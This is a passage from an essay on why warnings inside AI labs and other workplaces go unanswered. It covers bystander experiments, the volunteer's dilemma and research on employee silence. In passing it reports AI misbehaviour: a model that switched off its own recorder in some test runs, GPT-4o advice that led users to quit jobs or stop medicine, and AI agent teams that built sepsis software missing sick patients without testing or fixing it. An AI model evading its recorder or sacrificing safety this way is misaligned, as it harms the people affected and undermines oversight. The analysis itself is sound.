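The company could also undo the release. It watched early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. A company can reasonably act on weaker evidence when it can reverse the decision quickly, as long as someone is watching for trouble. But restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine on the new model's advice.

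All of this comes from OpenAI. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing admission, so the outline is probably accurate. But outsiders do not have the testers' own words, and the review attributes the decision only to "we". OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence for them is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

### Refusals at Meta and Google

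The best documented case outside OpenAI comes from Meta, because New Mexico's attorney general obtained the company's internal emails and messages for a lawsuit. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents show that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions.

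Staff also objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that such a product was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, wanted to block it. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet drawing partly on the Guardian, quoted these messages and a summary of a meeting that February. According to the summary, Zuckerberg thought Meta should frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

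Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee said staff had "pushed hard" for the controls.

Everyone at Meta knew who was deciding, and the people objecting were senior staff whose job was child safety. The problem was the recorded reason, a principle of free choice. It did not contradict Sinha and Davis's claim about what the product would do, or specify what evidence would change the decision. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police may have been a bad one, but an employee who disagreed at least knew what the case lacked to meet it.

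These documents call for some caution. The state, as plaintiff, chose which messages to file, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused it of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". A meeting summary is also one person's version of what someone else said.

Neither an employee's unsolicited warning nor a formal risk assessment stopped Google from releasing its new chatbot, Bard. In February 2023 the employee posted an internal message: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw it and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, which relied on a Bloomberg investigation. According to Digital Trends, which drew on the same investigation, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, overruled her own team's evaluation in March that Bard could cause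 harm and wasn't ready. Google released Bard to the public soon afterwards.

The evaluation reached Gennai, who had a duty to consider it, whereas none of the thousands who read the message had a duty to answer it. Responsibility for the decision is still not entirely clear, because Gennai said she had not made it alone, according to 9to5Google.

This record is too thin to show whether OpenAI turns down sound warnings more often than its competitors do. It covers four decisions, two of them OpenAI's, and the details from Google come from one news organisation's investigation.

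### What a reasoned refusal needs

When a lab turns down a warning, it should tell the person who raised it what evidence would have changed the decision. That person can then look for the evidence, or question the threshold with someone who can change it. The GPT-4o testers had no such threshold. OpenAI treated its safety tests as grounds for blocking a release, but it had no rule for how many testers had to be uneasy, or how uneasy they had to be, to block one.

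Fifteen months after the debate over the account, the plaintiffs, the province and the company still disagreed in public about who had refused to call the police. A one-line log entry with the decider's name, the date and the reason would have settled it. Naming the decider may also make that person read the chats more carefully, but it does nothing about conflicts of interest. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

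When a lab turns down a warning, it is often relying on a prediction, such as that a user isn't about to attack anyone or that customers will be happy with a new model. OpenAI checked its prediction about GPT-4o within days because it was monitoring how people used the update. It had no comparable way to check its prediction about the banned user. In February 2026 O'Leary committed OpenAI to periodically reviewing the thresholds its software uses to detect violent activity, and to continuing to analyse how the company assesses imminent and credible risk. Neither commitment requires anyone to reopen a case that staff have decided not to refer.

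A company that reviews warnings it turned down should choose some of them at random. If it reviews only the cases that ended in disaster, it will always conclude that its threshold for acting on a warning was too high.

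## Experiments on bystanders, from smoke-filled rooms to group email

At OpenAI, Meta and Google, people with authority considered warnings and rejected them. But when the researcher posted in the 400-person channel about a model switching off its recorder, nobody replied. Psychologists have studied this kind of inaction since the 1960s, mostly by staging an emergency and counting who responds.

The research began after a man killed Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and The New York Times reported that at least 38 witnesses had watched without helping. The story was badly wrong. According to *Bystander apathy*, a chapter of an introductory psychology text, five witnesses testified at the trial, and none had seen more than the killer kneeling or bending over Genovese. The psychologists who brought the correction to a wide audience in 2007 still found the experiments inspired by the story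 "extremely persuasive".

### A seizure over the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put 72 students each alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss personal problems with other students by intercom. The other students were recordings. One recorded student mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not ask the other listeners what they were doing. The experimenters timed how long the participant took to leave the room and tell an assistant down the hall.

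Eighty-five percent of the students who thought nobody else could hear reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut off, about two minutes in. So did 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four. Within six minutes, all the students who thought they were alone had reported it, compared with 62% of those in the largest groups. No student who had waited three minutes went for help after that.

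Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility. A listener in a group feels less responsible, expects less of the blame, and can assume someone else is already dealing with it. The students were in separate rooms, which rules out the rival explanation that they took their cue from other people's calm.

The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané believed they were still deciding whether to act. Students in the larger groups said the other listeners hadn't affected them, but the results contradict this. A lab that asks 400 people why they didn't answer a post may therefore learn little from their answers.

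The student's task was to report a problem to someone who could deal with it, so the experiment is also relevant to an engineer who notices a danger and wonders whether to mention it. Researchers have found a similar pattern, the voice bystander effect, among employees, who are less likely to report a problem to a manager when they think their colleagues also know about it.

A victim with five listeners would have been about as likely to get help in time as a victim with one, but would have waited longer for it. A student who believed that four others were listening had a 31% chance of reporting in time. If five such students really had been listening, and each had acted independently, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, compared with 85% for a lone listener. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim with one listener had about an even chance of getting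 help within 45 seconds, while a victim with five had none.

The largest group had only 13 students, but these figures suggest that when everyone can tell something is badly wrong, diffusion of responsibility delays help more than it prevents it.

### Smoke, calm faces and embarrassment

Most warnings inside a lab are less clear signs of danger than a man choking. Latané and Darley also tested how people react to an unclear danger, in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room through a vent in the wall.

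Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. Other students shared the room with two actors instructed to glance at the smoke and keep writing, and only one in ten of those students reported it. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in three of them, or 38%. If each participant had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it 98% of the time.

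So the group did far worse than one person in the smoke experiment, whereas in the seizure experiment it would eventually have done about as well. Diffusion of responsibility probably explains little of the difference, since the smoke threatened everyone in the room. Many of those who stayed had decided it was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the groups of real participants, the others were calm partly for the same reason.

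People also fear looking foolish. Darley and Latané thought this fear had held back some students in the seizure experiment, who worried about overreacting. The smoke experiment doesn't separate embarrassment from pluralistic ignorance, because a student who privately suspected a fire might have stayed put to avoid a scene and made up the explanation about steam afterwards. A silent alarm button under each desk would have helped tell the two apart. If many more students had raised the alarm when nobody could see them do it, embarrassment would have been the more likely cause.

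All three could be at work in the 400-person channel. The four runs may worry a reader who knows what the recorder is for. That reader may then notice that several senior colleagues are in the channel and none has objected, and conclude that they know there is no harm. But those colleagues may be in meetings or waiting for someone else to object. Silence in a chat channel is even less informative than a calm face, because it doesn't show who has read the message. The three emoji reactions make this worse, because they show that some people have read it and aren't alarmed.

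Asking "Shouldn't we stop the tests?" in front of 400 people is also embarrassing if the cause turns out to be a full disk. The reader could avoid the embarrassment by writing to the researcher privately, but then the others in the channel would see no more concern than before. It would help them more if someone with standing wrote in the channel that they didn't know whether the behaviour was harmless. That would hurt the writer's pride a little, but it would remove the impression that the experts have already judged the matter.

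### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also stay passive because it benefits them. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the problem as a game and links it to Darley and Latané's results.

Suppose that N people read a warning. Any of them can look into it by giving up something worth c to them, such as a free afternoon. If at least one does, everyone gains b, which is larger than c. They choose simultaneously, without consulting each other. Each would rather someone else did the work, but if nobody does it, they all miss out on b.

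The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Since the readers are alike and can't coordinate, suppose each stays passive with the same probability, q. A reader who acts gets b − c for certain. A reader who stays passive gets b unless the other N − 1 readers are all passive too, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so the passive reader's expected gain is b × (1 − q^(N−1)).

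In equilibrium the two must be equal, or everyone would switch to the better choice. So:

- q^(N−1) = c/b
- each person stays passive with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))
- nobody acts with probability q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If looking into the warning costs a fifth of what each person gains from it, c/b is 0.2, and the results are as follows.

| Readers | Chance that a given reader acts | Chance that nobody acts |
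|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 400 | 0.4% | 20% |

Most of the increase in the risk of silence comes with the first ten readers. Moving the researcher's post from a channel of 400 to a team of ten would lower that risk only from 20% to 17%. With a single reader the risk is zero, because that reader gains b − c by acting and nothing by waiting. Adding readers doesn't raise anyone's expected gain, which is still b − c, the same as they would get by doing the work themselves.

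Once a channel has more than a few readers, the effort of looking affects the chance that someone acts more than the number of readers does. If the researcher attached a script that repeated the runs in five minutes, c/b might fall to 0.01, and the chance that none of 400 people would act would fall to about 1%.

The game's assumptions don't fit a real channel very well. For example, it assumes that every reader knows the danger is real. Suppose instead that each reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that the four runs matter. The expected gain from checking falls to a tenth, so c/b rises from 0.2 to 2. Checking now takes more effort than it is worth to any one reader, so nobody does it, not even someone reading alone. It might still be well worth an afternoon to the company or the public, but in the game each reader weighs only their own gain.

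Real readers also differ in how easily they can check a problem. The engineer who wrote the recording program could perhaps check the disk in ten minutes, so everyone else may sensibly leave it to that engineer, but the engineer may be on holiday. Readers don't all choose at the same time, either. Someone who opens the channel on Friday can see that nobody has replied since Thursday and step in, though they can't see whether a colleague is quietly investigating.

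Economists have changed other assumptions and found that large groups can do better. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the burden of volunteering falls steeply as more people join in, and when it is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to succeed. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) assumed that people dislike not knowing how likely others are to act. In that model, someone always volunteers if the group is above a certain size.

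Actual players do not follow the basic formula closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once, in groups of three to about 100. Willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as the groups grew, and a higher cost discouraged people only in the smallest groups. The 20% figure should therefore not be used to predict what would happen in a lab. But the derivation does show that 400 sensible people who all want a danger dealt with can still leave it alone, even if none of them is lazy or afraid.

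### Messages to one person and to many

Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, tested diffusion of responsibility by email. They wrote to 400 graduate students, posing as a fellow student who couldn't find the web address of the university library. They randomly assigned each recipient a version of the message that showed it had gone to nobody else, or to 1, 14 or 49 others.

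Over two weeks, 36% of those who received the message alone or with one other person replied, against 14% of those who received it with 14 or 49 others. Within each of those two groups, recipients behaved much the same regardless of the exact number. This doesn't match the volunteer's dilemma, in which each person's chance of replying should fall from 11% with 15 recipients to 3% with 50 (with c/b at 0.2). People may have noticed only whether the list was short or long. Blair and colleagues pointed out that many email programs displayed only the first 10 to 15 names, although this message also gave the number in its text.

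The request was explicit and easy to understand, so pluralistic ignorance had little to do with the result. Sending it to a long list of recipients was enough to cut replies by more than half.

However, these figures may still suit the sender of a group email. If 50 people each have a 14% chance of replying, the sender can expect seven replies and will almost always get at least one, whereas a sender who writes to one person gets an answer about a third of the time. A big channel therefore works well for a simple question, such as where to find a charger.

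The researcher's post differed from the library email in ways that matter more than the number of readers. It contained some numbers and a screenshot but no request. A useful reply could take an afternoon and required some knowledge of the recorder, whereas any student who knew the library's address could answer the email. The post might have done better in the same channel if it had made a specific request, such as asking someone with access to the test machine to check whether the disk was full.

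Earlier studies mostly support the library experiment's result, though some are weaker evidence. Blair and colleagues describe a study by Markey (2000) in which someone entered 400 chat rooms over 30 days and asked how to look up a user's profile. Help took longer to arrive when more people were in the room, but that relationship nearly disappeared when the request named one of them. Markey did not assign the rooms at random, and crowded chat rooms differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how fast a question scrolls off the screen.

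Barron and Yechiam (2002) emailed people to ask whether a university had a biology faculty. People who were the only recipient replied more often, and more helpfully, than those who were one of five. A year later the same pair sent a survey, and nearly 17% of people contacted individually clicked on the link, compared with 6% of those contacted through a mailing list. But half of the mailing-list members who clicked finished the survey, compared with 36% of the others. Multiplying these rates gives completion rates of about 6% for individual messages and 3% for the mailing list, so individual messages still did better, but by a smaller margin than in clicks.

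Lewis and colleagues (2004) found that list size had no effect when they sent a survey to lists of 1, 2, 15 or 50 people. They suspected that even people who seemed to be the only recipient assumed many others had received it, because surveys need many answers. If so, a person who is sent a warning alone will feel responsible only if they believe nobody else has it.

These experiments are more than twenty years old, so they predate the chat programs in which labs now do much of their work. They also involved strangers, many of them students. Colleagues may reply more readily because they will meet the sender again, but they may also have hundreds of other messages to read. The age of a message probably matters too. Blair and colleagues expected people to be less likely to answer an old message, especially one sent to many others, because they would assume that somebody had already dealt with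 it, but they did not test this. If they were right, a reply to the researcher's post became less likely with every hour it went unanswered, although readers should have been able to tell from the lack of replies that somebody still needed to respond.

### When a crowd helps

The bystander effect is real on average, but it isn't very large and depends heavily on the situation. Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, usually considered a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognise these faster and feel more urgency. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another, and when they were physically present rather than imagined or connected remotely.

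People at a lab usually know at least some of the others in the channel, but they lack the other advantages. Four odd runs in 300 do not look like an emergency, and people see the other readers only as names on a list.

Outside the laboratory, bystanders can do much better than the early experiments suggest. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. According to Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of them, and intervention was most likely when the most people were around.

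This finding contradicts the seizure experiment less directly than it seems to, because Philpot and colleagues counted conflicts in which anybody helped, while Darley and Latané counted individuals who helped. Each person in a crowd can be less likely to act while the victim is more likely to get help, just as 50 recipients of the library email would together send more replies than one. The footage does count against the volunteer's dilemma, in which a larger group is less likely to produce even one volunteer.

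A street fight is also loud and easy to recognise, and bystanders can see whether anyone has stepped in. A lab could give its channel some of these features, for instance by having a standard label for possible dangers and marking each labelled post as open until a named person takes it on. Someone who saw the post still open on Friday would then know that nobody had taken it on. This might reduce diffusion of responsibility, but not if staff are too embarrassed to use the label, or use it so often that everyone stops looking.

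### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can have AI agents build the same product thirty times, changing only who is responsible for safety, which psychologists can't easily do with a human company. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model in *Aligning AI Teams*. They used five models, all from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

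In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

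The teams sacrificed much more safety. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. Agents on teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a repair, the difference shrank to four points. They concluded that diffusion of responsibility explained most of the gap on this task.

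That conclusion depends on how well the researchers measured those behaviours. They used another AI model to classify what the agents had done from their records, and it was given the outcome of each run beforehand. This risks the same hindsight bias that affects accident investigators. The researchers guarded against it by requiring a word-for-word quotation as evidence for each finding.

Three other remedies failed to close the gap: telling every coder it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, having the agents review one another's work, and requiring coders to take safety concerns to the project manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

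Making one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the average score by 26 points over an ordinary team. This worked well with three models but inconsistently with two. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work, and it raised the score by 32 points.

The safety lead and the project manager were each the one agent in charge of safety in their arrangement, but their duties differed. The project manager waited for coders to raise concerns, and a coder who had tested only its own part of the program might have none. The safety lead had to make sure that the finished program worked safely, so it had a reason to look for trouble. The researchers did not directly test whether this difference explains the results. If it does, a lab that only tells staff where to send concerns will miss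 the dangers that fall between two people's jobs.

The results were less clear in two other sets of tasks. When agents built a program to recommend news articles, teams again scored lower on safety, by 3 to 17 points, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. When agents wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team made the proposals more ethical than a single agent's for one model, Claude Opus 4.1.

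AI agents are an imperfect stand-in for a lab's employees. Developers train them to follow instructions closely, and as Srinivasan and colleagues noted, keeping to an assigned task is often sensible. But an engineer assigned to fix a slow program could make the same argument. The agents also had no careers to protect, so the study suggests that dividing up the work can be enough to let a danger through even when nobody has reason to be afraid. This makes it useful for judging remedies meant to reduce fear.

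### Naming one person

A researcher who wants an answer should ask a particular person for a particular thing by a particular time, even in the same 400-person channel. Others can still contribute, but they know who is supposed to reply. The evidence comes from chat rooms, email and AI agents, and none of it from warnings at a company, but most of it supports this approach, which takes almost no effort to try.

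The volunteer's dilemma helps explain why naming one person should work. In one equilibrium of the game, everyone takes a chance that someone else will act. The game also has equilibria in which one person always acts and the rest never do. With 400 readers there are 400 of these, one for each possible volunteer, and the readers have no way to agree on which to follow. Naming someone tells them which. The named person knows that nobody else will act, and so does better by acting. In real life, that person will also be blamed if they do nothing.

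Naming one person also gives the other 399 people even less reason to look, so a reply depends on one reader who may be ill, asleep or about to change teams. In the library experiment, nearly two-thirds of the people who received the email alone or with one other recipient never answered. Naming a person therefore works best with a deadline and a substitute, who gets the question if the first person doesn't answer in time.

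The poster may not know whom to name, particularly when the danger lies outside their own field. A lab can solve this by giving each large channel a duty reader, with a new person taking the role every week. The duty reader would not need to understand every warning, only to find someone who did and make sure that person replied. The students in the seizure experiment did not have to work out whom to tell, because everyone who left their room saw the assistant at the end of the hall and went straight there.

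A named person also needs enough authority and has to ask the right question. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' work could change any file, whereas a junior duty reader who can't stop a test may only be able to pass the warning on to a busy director. OpenAI's on-call staff were clearly responsible for the alert of 27 June, yet they let the test continue. Putting someone in charge of a warning makes them more likely to look at it, but they can still misunderstand it.

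## Why employees who know of a problem do not report it

Researchers have long explained silence at work by fear and by futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing. A newer explanation draws on the bystander experiments. Most participants in those experiments, though, were dealing with strangers and had no career at stake. An employee who reports a problem usually takes it to the person who sets their pay and assigns their work, and has to keep working with that person afterward. The employee may also know who else has noticed the problem and what happened to the last colleague who complained.

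### When colleagues know too

Many workplaces have open secrets, problems that most of the staff know about but nobody takes to a manager. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The voice bystander effect* that some problems go unreported partly because so many people know about them. Employees feel less responsible for passing on information the more they think their colleagues already have it.

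Researchers first surveyed 132 employees and 25 managers who worked in teams at a large electronics company. Employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought their colleagues also knew about, according to *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), an article from Maryland Smith, the business school where two of the researchers worked. The survey alone can't show that this belief caused the reluctance, because widely known problems may also be older or harder to fix, and people might keep quiet for those reasons.

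Experiments can address this objection by varying how many people know about a problem while keeping the problem the same. Hussain and colleagues ran one in a laboratory, where they placed 163 business students in a small hierarchy, and another online, where 440 American workers read about a situation at work. Both supported the explanation. However, the students had no jobs to lose, and the workers were responding to an imaginary situation, in which speaking up is easier. The survey covered real employees with real managers but couldn't isolate the cause. Since the three studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly convincing.

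In all three, participants who thought their colleagues knew spoke up less, even after the researchers statistically controlled for whether participants felt safe speaking and whether they thought it would make a difference. A lab could therefore have open secrets even if nobody there was afraid and everyone trusted the leaders to listen. Fear and a sense of futility could still matter, and because questionnaires measure them only roughly, some of what looks like diffusion of responsibility may be fear or futility that the questions missed.

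Hussain and colleagues also expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's colleagues were, on average, on good terms with the manager, and their results supported this. An employee whose colleagues talk to the manager every day can easily assume that one of them will mention the problem. The Institute for PR, which summarised the research for practitioners, warned that sharing information widely and building strong relationships, both normally good practice, can have this "dark side".

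At AI labs, a chat channel can spread an odd test result to hundreds of people within an hour, and at some labs any of them could write to an executive. A Maryland Smith article about Tesla similarly suggested that online rumour mills might hinder reform even though they encourage employees to talk, because each person who reads about a problem feels less obliged to risk a backlash by reporting it. That goes beyond what the three studies tested, but it is a reasonable extension of them.

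It is less certain that managers hear about fewer problems as a result. As in the seizure experiment, several reluctant people can together be as likely to produce a report as one willing person. If an employee who alone knows of a problem has a 50% chance of reporting it, five people deciding independently would each need only a 13% chance to match that. But members of a team have the same manager and see the same colleagues saying nothing, so their decisions are not really independent, and they may well all stay silent.

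Speaking up can also spread. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* combined an experiment with repeated surveys of employees about their experiences at work, and found that seeing a coworker speak up inspired observers to speak up more themselves. An employee who knows only that others have seen a problem may leave it to them, while one who has watched a colleague report it may be more willing to add a second observation. This is a reason to report some concerns where the rest of the team can see them, even when a private message would be easier.

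The Institute for PR advises managers to emphasise what each employee can contribute that others can't. For example, a manager could ask the engineer who maintains the recording program what they think of the four odd runs, instead of ending the meeting with "Any concerns?"

### Fear of a bad reputation

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise something important with their bosses. They most often said they feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which could damage relationships they valued. Some feared punishment, and others thought speaking up would be pointless.

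These answers suggest that rules against sacking people for speaking up address only part of what employees fear. A manager can stop inviting someone to planning meetings without breaking such a rule. One insider at an AI company told AIWI, which campaigns for published whistleblowing policies, that using the official channels would probably bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

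Forty interviews are too few to show how common each reason is among employees in general. Such interviews could also miss the voice bystander effect almost entirely, because employees, like the students in the seizure experiment, may not realise that other people influenced them.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will suffer for speaking up. Edmondson measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company, partly by asking members whether their team held mistakes against people. Members of teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback. The study doesn't prove that safety caused this behaviour, since discussing errors without anyone suffering for it probably also makes teams feel safer.

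Psychological safety is a property of a team, so it can differ widely between two groups on the same floor. A lab that averages its staff survey over 2,000 people could report a healthy score even if nobody on the nine-person team that tests for dangerous capabilities dares to contradict the boss.

Some fear doesn't depend on the present manager at all. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson described unspoken rules that people take for granted about speaking up. They identified five such beliefs:

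- A boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

People who believed these things more strongly tended to stay silent more. Employees may have learned the rules in earlier jobs or at school, so a new manager who really welcomes criticism may still not hear any for some time.

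The rule about solid data probably causes the most trouble in a research organisation, because scientists learn not to announce a result they can't support. That habit is better suited to writing papers than to reporting dangers. The researcher who saw a model switch off its recorder in four of 300 runs had no explanation and no solution. A more careful researcher might have spent another week on it before telling anyone, and may have done so without feeling afraid, simply because the result didn't seem ready.

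Employees also find it harder to report problems than to suggest improvements. In the research review *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison (2022) noted that raising problems makes speakers more anxious, while making suggestions makes them prouder. Morrison's 2014 review of the same name cited a finding by Liang and colleagues that psychological safety matters more for raising problems than for making suggestions. Staff who give a director plenty of ideas for better tools may therefore be slower to report a danger.

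### The belief that it won't help

An employee can feel safe speaking up and still think it futile. In *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence*, Huang, Wilkinson and Barry (2023) argued that psychological safety does not explain enough on its own. They pointed to voice efficacy, the extent to which people believe that speaking up will get the result they want.

Huang and colleagues introduced the concept of contextual voice efficacy, the extent to which an organisation lets employees be heard and acts on what they tell it. They proposed that when this is weak, employees who mainly want to help the organisation fall silent, whereas those who feel wronged, or whose own interests are at stake, may turn to open conflict, including whistleblowing. They offered this as a theory for others to test. If it is right, a lab that ignores warnings will eventually hear mostly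 from its angriest employees, and its leaders may come to think that only disgruntled employees raise concerns.

Employees who stay silent out of fear need a different remedy from those who expect reporting to achieve nothing. An anonymous hotline protects the first group but gives the second no more reason to report than email does. The two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives about monitoring got an answer about the release date. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone punished them. A colleague who heard about the exchange might still have concluded that another email would be a waste of time, and a promise not to retaliate would not have changed that.

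AIWI examined the cases of six publicly identified AI whistleblowers. All six raised their concerns internally before going outside the company, and some change at the company followed in every case. One of them, Timnit Gebru, had a manager's approval for a paper on AI ethics at Google before executives blocked its publication. AIWI writes that Google pushed Gebru out, though the company called her departure a resignation. According to AIWI, the case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit.

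An employee who reads these six cases could conclude either that speaking up is futile or that it isn't. Speaking up eventually led to something, but in each case the person also had to go outside the lab. The cases are also a poor guide to the usual result, because there are only six and all of them became public.

### Speaking up and holding back

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that how much employees held back depended most on psychological safety, while how much they spoke up depended most on whether they thought they could have an impact. They combined the results of earlier studies and followed a group of employees for six months. Researchers had long treated silence as the absence of speaking up, so that whatever encouraged one would automatically reduce the other. In Morrison's review of 158 papers from 2014 to 2021, this finding most challenges that assumption.

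Sherf and colleagues explained voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding concerns) with two separate systems that regulate behaviour. One drives people towards things they want, and the other makes them hold back from threats. An engineer who posts ten suggestions a month but says nothing about a flaw in the director's favourite project would score high on both voice and silence. A new colleague who has noticed no problems and offers no ideas would score low on both.

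Counting warnings is therefore a poor way for a lab to find out whether staff are withholding any. Showing staff that earlier warnings led to fixes might double the number of reports while they still withhold the most awkward ones. Making staff feel safer might lead them to report those few without changing the total much. The lab would have to ask staff directly, preferably anonymously, whether they had held anything back.

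The finding also makes the distinction between fear and futility less sharp, since both can contribute to the same decision even when one has more influence. It suggests that a lab that addresses only one of them will leave part of the problem in place.

Adding channels may not make people more candid. Morrison described research in which employees with better access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but were selective about raising anything that might disturb harmony in the group. A warning that a colleague's test is unsafe would probably disturb that harmony a good deal.

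Most of this research measures whether employees make constructive suggestions, which is milder than warning about a dangerous AI system. Its standard questionnaires don't cover reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud, and Morrison considered this the field's most significant blind spot. Researchers have also tended to equate helping others with helping the organisation. An engineer who wants to delay a release for the public's sake may be acting against the organisation's interests, so questions about constructive suggestions are an unreliable way to predict what that engineer will do.

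Even employees who speak up can hold a great deal back. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, Tamme and colleagues (2026) studied employees at a global consulting firm who rated several aspects of their work and then discussed the same subjects aloud with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 first sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and then voiced a substantial concern. Employees often softened these concerns, avoided saying who was responsible, or limited how much they disclosed. How much they did this varied with how legitimate they thought the process was.

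Fear may not explain all of the gap between ratings and interviews. Someone can honestly rate a project four out of five and then, when an interviewer asks follow-up questions, describe the fault that kept it from getting a five. It is more worrying for a lab when employees soften their warnings. An engineer who is alarmed by a test may tell a manager that it "could be worth a look at some point", and the manager may reasonably take this as a suggestion and put it at the bottom of the list, while the engineer remembers giving a warning.

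### Surveys of people who work on AI

In a Movchan Agency survey of AI workers, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% mentioned fear of losing an ownership stake in the company.

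The headline figure is much less informative than it looks. It covers doubts about a product's accuracy as well as dangers, so someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass counts the same as someone who hid a serious flaw. The question is also worded around professional risk, so the answers can't show how many people stayed silent because they thought speaking up was pointless or left it to a colleague. Some may have kept quiet in a meeting but emailed their manager about the problem afterward. "AI workers" could also include people who have never worked at a frontier lab.

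Milliken and colleagues found that 85% of their interviewees, none of whom worked in AI, had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue. The questions and samples differ too much for a proper comparison, but the 82% figure is not evidence that people who work on AI are more silent than anyone else. The reasons the AI workers gave, blacklisting and equity, are more useful than the rate because they point to consequences of speaking up that labs could change.

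No published survey yet shows what share of frontier-lab staff know and trust their reporting channels. AIWI bases its claim that many do not on interviews with current and former insiders, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. AIWI is now running an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they know. AIWI plans to publish a report.

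Anonymity makes it hard to verify that survey respondents work at a lab. AIWI recruits through routes it considers verified and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although the web page describing these checks promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that identifies people, but a nervous employee could easily see a contradiction and close the page.

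The people who answer the survey may not be typical. Staff with a grievance have more reason to take part, while the most frightened may avoid even an anonymous form. Every question is optional, including the one about the employer, so the results may not allow comparisons between labs. AIWI says it does not intend to make any. The survey could still help a great deal by distinguishing people who don't know a reporting channel exists from people who know of it but wouldn't use it.

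Earlier evidence that lab staff have concerns to report comes from a study commissioned by the US government. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, quoted a co-author as saying that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". These employees talked to outside researchers, but that doesn't show whether they had told their managers, who might have heard the same concerns and disagreed.

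### Are AI labs different?

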